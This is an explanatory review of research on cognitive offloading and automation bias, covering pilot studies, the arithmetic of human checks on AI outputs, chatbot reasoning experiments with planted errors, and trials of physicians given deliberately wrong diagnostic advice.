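# Handing high-stakes decisions to AI systems, and human checking of what they produce

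## What cognitive offloading and automation bias are

Cognitive offloading is using something outside your head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system, to do mental work you would otherwise do yourself. Automation bias, one way offloading goes wrong, is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. Psychologists studied both long before chatbots existed. They matter more in practice now because hospitals, armed forces and courts take recommendations from AI systems on matters of life and liberty, and commonly keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. This catches errors only if that person notices when the output is wrong.

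### Cognitive offloading

The psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the usual definition of the term as physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding. Examples include tilting one's head to read rotated text and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* adds pen and paper, hand gestures and the internet. AI systems fit this definition somewhat less well, because a reminder gives back what its owner put in, whereas a diagnostic model or a chatbot supplies a conclusion that the user never reached.

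People offload more when a task is harder to do unaided. They also decide what to offload based on their own estimates of their abilities. *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, in Neuroscience News, lists as one of the review's main points that these estimates can be wrong and lead to poor choices. For example, someone might write down things they would have remembered anyway because they underrate their memory, or miss an appointment they didn't write down because they overrate it.

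Cognitive offloading is often worthwhile. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from US aircraft carriers. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still has to watch the launch closely. Offloading makes sense here because the computer does the job better than an elite pilot, and the job is narrow and much the same each time. It makes less sense where nobody knows how often the tool fails, or where its failures look just like its successes.

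Even simple offloading has a drawback of the second kind. In the experiments reported in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people stored information outside their heads, and the researchers secretly added an item to it. Participants rarely noticed, and many later remembered the added item as if it had been there all along.

### Automation bias and its cockpit origins

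The idea of automation bias took shape in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays had replaced many of the dials and software had taken over much of the navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no alert sounded. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

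Their pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make either error. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, expecting them to check more carefully, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation the researchers found afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

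Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then ran a better-controlled test, reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). They put 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those without it. The comparison group's performance shows that the instruments carried enough information to get the answer right, and that ordinary volunteers could use it.

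Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell bias from bad luck. Anyone who keeps following an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually make a mistake by doing so, even though following it may have been wise. A commission error alone therefore doesn't prove automation bias. It is automation bias if the person had access to evidence against the recommendation and would probably have used that evidence if there had been no recommendation. Shaw and Nave use a narrower term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI answer without forming any judgement of one's own.

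The opposite failing is algorithm aversion: rejecting an automated recommendation that is right, or a system known to be more accurate than oneself. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes this result as one of its starting points. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion are distinct, not two ends of a single scale of trust, since a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms.

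The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is likely to be right and questioning it when it is not. Moderate trust does not achieve this. Someone who overrides every tenth output at random trusts the system moderately but does not improve the results. Calibration requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, which usually means looking at the evidence.

### Why an accurate system lowers vigilance

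Looking at the evidence takes effort, and with a good system it rarely reveals an error. Suppose that a full check takes five minutes. If the system is right 95% of the time, the checker finds an error about once in 20 cases, or once every 100 minutes. If it is right 99.5% of the time, the checker finds an error about once in 200 cases, or once every 17 hours or so. Because the effort so rarely leads to a correction, the checker begins to skim, and later looks only at outputs that seem odd. This habit seems safe to the checker because almost everything accepted is correct, and an error that slips by usually looks at the time like any other accepted output.

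Beck and colleagues tested the effort part of this account with 2,784 participants. Each saw tables from company reports alongside carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and had to judge whether the figures were right. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The second group accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. The experiment varied the effort needed to correct an error, not the effort needed to find one, so some participants may have noticed a mistake and accepted it anyway, which would leave anyone relying on the figures with the same error as if it had been missed.

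Checking a better system less is partly good sense, but it can cause harm because errors are often concentrated in certain kinds of case or have serious consequences. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable medical system can encounter a kind of case unlike those in its training data and keep confidently predicting a low risk of cancer, while a busy clinician, used to the system being right, stops considering alternatives. The clinician's habit of trusting the system, formed on easy cases, is dangerous in a case like this.

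Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) is the most influential account of what happens in the checker's mind. It explains complacency and bias in terms of attention. An operator's attention is limited, and when several tasks compete for it, the operator gives less of it to the one that the automation seems to be handling. On their view, a person may even look at an instrument that contradicts the system and not take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably remove it.

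It is less clear how much competing tasks contribute to automation bias. For *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) went through 890 papers and kept 40 in which people could both check the automation and do the task by hand. Most researchers had held that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones where checking the answer was complicated. They suggested that automation bias depends on mental load, whether that comes from many tasks or one hard one. But an experiment by Lyell's own group, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, does not fit this explanation neatly. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed how often they did so. Correct alerts greatly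 reduced prescribing errors, which is why hospitals want such software.

Lyell and Coiera's review, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently and highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. The step-by-step account predicts this, since an aid's periods of low accuracy keep reminding users to check. But the aids differed in both average accuracy and consistency, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The finding also doesn't mean that a less accurate aid is safer, because a more accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, even though people catch a smaller share of them. Lyell and Coiera acknowledged that few studies in the literature reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

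### Counting both kinds of error

An example with invented numbers shows what this means for a human check. A model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A person reviews every output, accepts 70% of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the right ones. When the person overrides a wrong output, the replacement is always correct, which is a generous assumption.

| | Model wrong (50 cases) | Model right (950 cases) |
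|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 35 errors remain | 931 correct |
| Checker overrides | 15 errors corrected | 19 new errors |

That makes 35 + 19 = 54 errors, four more than the model would have made without the check. If an organisation counted only the corrections, it would see that staff caught 15 mistakes and consider the check a success. If it counted only the 35 accepted mistakes, it would conclude that its staff trust the model too much and might urge them to override it more often, which could easily add to the 19.

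Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the checker detects) and *v* the share of right outputs that the checker overrides. The check removes *ec* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*)*v*, so it lowers the total only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*v*. In the example, the catch rate is 30%, and it would have to exceed 38% for the check to reduce errors. The required catch rate rises as the model improves. If the model made 10 errors instead of 50 and the checker's catch and override rates stayed the same, 7 errors would remain and the checker would add about 20, for a total of 27, compared with 10 without the check.

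In practice, errors are seldom equally bad, although the discussion above treats them as if they were. A hospital may gladly accept 19 needless follow-up scans in exchange for finding 15 tumours, but it has to count both to decide.

Research has found a similar pattern. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, cite a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often failed to beat the better of the two working alone. They propose measuring the gain by subtracting the better partner's performance from the pair's, then dividing by the better partner's performance. In the example, if the model is more accurate than the checker working alone, the gain is (0.946 − 0.950) / 0.950, or about −0.4%. The organisation therefore loses a little accuracy and also pays for 1,000 reviews.

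### The evidence with current AI

Most of the research so far concerns older and simpler automation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. They cite evidence from highly automated tasks and from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and write that evidence for tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and duration of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

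Some of the studies they describe provide stronger evidence than others. Their main example is Beck and colleagues' experiment, in which people who thought well of AI missed more of its errors. That experiment had known right answers and a large sample, but its participants were online workers with little at stake. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those it suggested. This influence is worrying, but opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so the result cannot show that anyone relied on the chatbot more than its accuracy warranted. A study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking. However, the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike effortful thinking may be more likely to use the tools.

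Bengio and colleagues are cautious about remedies. Many of the proposals, such as making people more accountable or varying their tasks to keep them engaged, come from research on other kinds of automation. For AI, they mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff accept outputs they should question. They also note that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, so measures that force them to do the work unaided take away some of that convenience.

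The largest gap they identify is the lack of long-term evidence. Outside researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in practice, and few studies follow the same users for long, so gradual effects such as loss of skill are hard to measure. The same gap limits the evidence for the account of vigilance above, which concerns habits that form over weeks or months of mostly correct output, whereas each participant in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw only ten tables.

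## Reasoning experiments in which a chatbot was secretly wrong

Beck and colleagues asked participants to check an AI system's figures. Most people who use a chatbot haven't been told to check it. They ask a question, read the reply and decide what to do with it. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, studied this more ordinary situation in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they gave participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that participants were free to ignore, and secretly made the chatbot wrong about half the time.

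### The Wharton experiments

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known question, quoted in *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives*, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The standard questions have become too famous to work well. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found that over half of 142 online volunteers had already seen at least one of them. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles of the same type.

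In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation either way. On any other subject it behaved normally. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers planted the errors.

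People without the chatbot got 45.8% of their answers right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, and the percentages include the puzzles on which they didn't, so they measure the effect of having a chatbot available. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 without the chatbot and 77.0 with it. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

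### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

Press reports give two different rates for how often people accepted wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives 80%, rounded from 79.8% in the first experiment. That rate covers only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles set up this way.

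The other figure, 73.2%, is the same measure pooled across all the experiments. In another 19.7% of these cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave counted attempts at puzzles, not people, though Digital Today reported that 73.2% of chatbot users accept wrong answers.

Neither figure measures how many errors the chatbot caused. Its wrong answer was always the one that the puzzle suggests, so a person who had already thought "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot agree counts as having followed it. People got more than half of the answers wrong even without a chatbot, so the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, the drop equals about 27 lost right answers for every 100 wrong replies. That is a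 large effect, but only a third of the size that the 80% figure suggests.

The rates still help in judging how useful people like these would be as checkers. In the first experiment they overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. By the inequality in the previous section, a check with those rates reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 27% of the time, even if every rejected wrong answer is replaced by a right one. Few organisations would deploy a system that was wrong that often. However, the rates would probably change with a better system, and nobody had asked these participants to act as checkers.

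### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and by nearly as much, from 51.9% to 38.9%, on the others. It did not make people follow wrong advice more often, which they did 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

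In their pooled analysis, Shaw and Nave do find more surrender relative to successful overrides under time pressure, but largely because fewer of the people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. With the time limit, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases. A person in a hurry may distrust a recommendation but be unable to find a better answer.

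The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, tested payment and feedback as a remedy. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table compares their accuracy with the other participants' accuracy.

| Share of answers correct | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
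|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people overrode, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). If they had just become more suspicious of the chatbot in general, they would have rejected more right answers too, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

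Even so, they followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they asked for. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback and by about 19 with them, because people working alone had improved even more. The figures without a chatbot rest on one puzzle per person, so the increase may be chance, but nothing here suggests that motivated people were safe from bad advice. Overall, they got 63.3% right with the chatbot that was wrong half the time, about the same as on their own.

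Because the same participants received both the pay and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The distinction matters in practice because an employer can reward accuracy, but in few jobs do people get feedback seconds after every decision. A doctor or an intelligence analyst may never learn that an answer they accepted was wrong.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice, while those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a two-minute intelligence test, were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that an organisation which lets its keenest AI users volunteer as checkers may be choosing the wrong people.

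### Surrender or a reasonable bet

Shaw and Nave interpret their results by distinguishing offloading from surrender. They use "offloading" to mean handing a specific task to a tool while staying in charge of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of using a calculator. People surrender when they let the AI's answer replace their own reasoning.

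To measure surrender and offloading, the researchers looked at cases where someone asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer. They counted following the answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. This is a rough proxy for how people were thinking. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it had formed a judgement, but counts as having surrendered. Someone who ignored the chatbot's reply and did the arithmetic counts as having offloaded, though they offloaded nothing. The count also leaves out people who copied a right answer without thinking.

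A participant might also have followed the chatbot because it seemed likely to be right. People know that ChatGPT usually gets short arithmetic puzzles right. Nobody had told participants about the hidden instructions, and in the first experiment mistakes carried no penalty. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be sensible. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave agrees that surrendering makes sense when the AI is right. He says the two main findings are that people do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong, and that they become more confident.

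However, reasonable reliance on the chatbot would produce both findings. People who rely on a good source do badly when it fails, and have grounds for feeling more confident in general. Relying on even the rigged chatbot helped on average. The mean of the 71.0% and the 31.5% from the first experiment is about 51%, which is better than the 45.8% that people managed alone. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, they would have been better off without the chatbot only if it was right less than about 36% of the time.

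The best argument against the betting explanation is that, as Shaw points out in the same call, participants needed only a little checking to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the bat-and-ball case, they only had to add two prices. The third experiment is also some evidence against the explanation. As the paper argues, people who defer because they think a source is accurate should defer less once feedback exposes its errors. Participants did defer less, but they still followed most of the wrong answers. However, each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot, about three of them with wrong answers, and the 57.7% average includes answers given before any feedback had arrived. Someone who stopped trusting the chatbot after it failed once or twice would still add to that average.

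The experiments show that a wrong chatbot leads people into errors they would often have avoided alone. Identifying automation bias requires this comparison with people working alone. The experiments do not show that these people stopped thinking. If the researchers had collected each person's own answer before revealing the chatbot's, they could have separated those who adopted its answer from those who already agreed with it.

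The difference matters to an organisation because it determines what help staff need. Staff who are making a reasonable bet need to know where the system tends to fail, whereas those who no longer form a judgement need a procedure that makes them commit to one before consulting the system.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply the term "surrender" outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, attributes a decline in what students retained to surrender, on the grounds that calculators and spreadsheets had caused no such decline. That fits Shaw and Nave's account, but students who knowingly delegated work they didn't care to learn would also retain less.

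### Giving up on "I don't know"

Unlike the Wharton puzzles, many real questions don't contain everything needed to answer them, and the best response may be to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit it when they don't know and an AI answer is available. In five experiments, a total of 3,132 people each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model variously named two kinds of Fiat and an Alfa Romeo.

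In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded replies, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. The third experiment also measured confidence. When participants were not paid for accuracy, access to AI raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

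The last three experiments tested whether money would help. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". When the researchers stated this rule only once, at the start, it had no significant effect on how often people declined to answer. In the fourth and fifth experiments, they repeated it with every question. The fifth also displayed the AI's reply automatically, as many search engines now do.

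| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Willingness to decline to answer had fallen by 30 percentage points or more, and pay restored about six of them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. When the AI was optional, pay made people consult it less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Pay also made people with AI answer more questions correctly. Participants did not get the question-by-question feedback that Shaw and Nave provided, so money alone does seem to help a little, although Beck and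 colleagues' bonus made no consistent difference. The pay was not enough to make declining attractive. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant with AI on request lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right on the rest. Someone used to models like these had some reason to expect a good answer. And a person who has been given a plausible answer has less reason to say "I don't know".

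The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse. Among unpaid participants, those with AI got 9.2% right and those without it got 27.5%, so people with AI must have given up many answers that they knew or would have guessed. Of the 18 recorded replies, one (a green turtle) counts as correct under the researchers' marking scheme and another (a white football kit with blue trim) arguably does, so someone who copied every reply would score between 6% and 11%. The unpaid participants who saw these replies scored between 7% and 11%, so whatever they knew about the films added almost nothing to their results.

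### Limits of the two sets of experiments

Most of the participants were online volunteers paid small sums. The main exceptions were in the first Wharton experiment and part of the second, which took place in a laboratory and gave similar results. Everyone took part in a single session, so the experiments could not show the habits that form over months of use. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw calls the work a "clean demonstration" rather than a full account of how people use AI.

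Shaw and Nave planted the mistake that each puzzle invites, which must be among the hardest to notice, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that few viewers would remember. People would presumably catch more errors that looked odd or contradicted something they knew well.

The chatbots' error rates were far higher than an organisation would tolerate in a working system, and people may check a more accurate system less. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right. Neither team tested experts, such as physicians, whose training gives them more to check an answer against.

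## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice by ChatGPT

In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

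### The trial in Pakistan

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. Physicians could consult conventional reference sources and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

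The trial's registration, which appears in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. It gives no example, so it is hard to judge how much care a physician would have needed to spot one.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis, correct finding and correct next step earned one point. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, so the score depends heavily on that one answer. In an earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the team had planned to give the final diagnosis only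 two points.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The preprint's 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points is probably too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 264 case scores were independent, but each physician supplied six, and a physician who trusts the advice may get several wrong. On the final diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

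These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. It would be larger among the physicians who opened the recommendations.

However, the 28-point gap combines any harm from the errors with the loss of correct advice, and the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two. An earlier trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, indicates how large that loss could be. Physicians there scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. This is almost the same as the 28-point gap, so the wrong recommendations may have done little harm beyond failing to help. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the trials may not have used equally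 hard cases or the same scoring.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites better evidence of actual damage, from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. In that study, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI recommendations.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have lowered the physicians' scores, so the trial doesn't isolate deference to machines, which is what "automation bias" suggests to most readers. Older research gives them some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes experiments in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. A suggestion may lead people to look for findings that fit it, regardless of its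 source.

A trial could show whether the ChatGPT label itself makes physicians more likely to follow wrong advice. One group would get wrong recommendations attributed to ChatGPT, another would get the same recommendations attributed to a colleague, and a third would get none. If the ChatGPT group did worse than the colleague group, the label must be responsible, because nothing else differed. If the two did equally badly, physicians were giving too much weight to advice in general. The third group would show whether either kind of advice was worse than none. The researchers would also have to tell physicians that ChatGPT and the colleague had the same track record. Otherwise, physicians might follow ChatGPT more often because they had good reason to think it more accurate.

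The objection is right about the cause, but patients are no better off if their physician would have believed a mistaken colleague too. Software can also comment on every patient, whereas physicians ask colleagues about only a few. The objection matters most in choosing a remedy. If physicians too readily trust any confident second opinion, teaching them about language models may do little to protect them. The participants had just had 20 hours of such teaching, but the trial had no untrained group, so its results can't be used to tell whether the teaching helped.

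### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician saw deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a two-part prompt, which the researchers call a nudge.

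The first part was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it is sometimes wrong. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

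The group with the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the gap in the first trial, though the model had changed and the interval includes a very small benefit. Because the same physicians saw both the light and the general warning, the trial can't separate their effects. The light seems the more likely cause, since a general warning can't show a physician which of the six recommendations to doubt.

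Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT's general accuracy is 85%. It recommends a wrong diagnosis, and the three models rate it at 90, 60 and 45. The average is 65, so the light turns red and the physician knows to look again. If all three models instead rate the wrong diagnosis highly, at 95, 92 and 95, the average is 94 and the light is orange, as it would be for many correct recommendations. The light can also be orange when one model gives a lower rating, since 95, 95 and 70 average 87.

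So the light works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that, in general, a second reader adds safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same family as the model that gave the advice. Models from different companies can also share errors.

The trial probably understates this problem. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a model can fairly easily object to a diagnosis it would never have proposed. In a clinic, the wrong recommendations would be ones that a leading model had produced itself, so other leading models would be more likely to agree with them.

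### When the model does better alone

Using three models to flag which recommendations physicians should doubt raises the question of what the physicians add. Rodman was also one of the researchers behind the trial that made this question prominent, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone.

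The same paper describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI generally did better than people alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

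In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, keeping humans in the loop to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They attribute this to algorithm aversion and to the loss of skill among physicians who rely on AI. Two of the four have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model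 to treat them. That is a reasonable question about what patients want, but it doesn't show whether physicians or AI make fewer errors.

The trials of 2026 are less uniform than the essay suggests. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but tested a custom version of GPT-4 that set its own analysis beside the clinician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The differences between the AI and the two assisted groups were not statistically significant, although a trial of this size could miss a gap of a few points. Much of the shortfall in 2024 may therefore have come from giving physicians a chatbot without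 these features.

Clinicians who answered first improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. But the AI's second opinion was not very independent, because it had read the clinician's answer and apparently followed it. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

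In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw the answers and cited sources of CORA, a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but stayed below CORA's own accuracy, which was 87.5% when calculated from the paper's counts.

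| | CORA wrong (92 answers) | CORA right (644 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 31 | 577 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 61 | 67 |

As a check on CORA, the physicians removed 31 errors and added 67, raising the total from 92 to 128. In 61 of the 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and failed to correct it after seeing the right one. At these rates, the check would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong more than about 24% of the time. The threshold for Shaw and Nave's volunteers was close to that, at 27%, so medical training had not made these physicians much more useful than the volunteers as checkers of a system that was better than they were.

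Citations influenced physicians whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Without a supporting source, physicians who had been wrong also rejected CORA's right answer in 33 of 50 cases, so the 23 of 25 mostly reflects physicians sticking to their own view rather than good judgement. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be quicker to see support for it.

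Chanda and colleagues' questions came from public test sets, which could have been in the model's training data. CORA with a Llama 4 model correctly answered 62.2% of open-ended questions from newer case reports. The formats are too different for a direct comparison, but diagnosing a hospital's next patient is more like the second test, and a less accurate model leaves more errors for a checker to correct.

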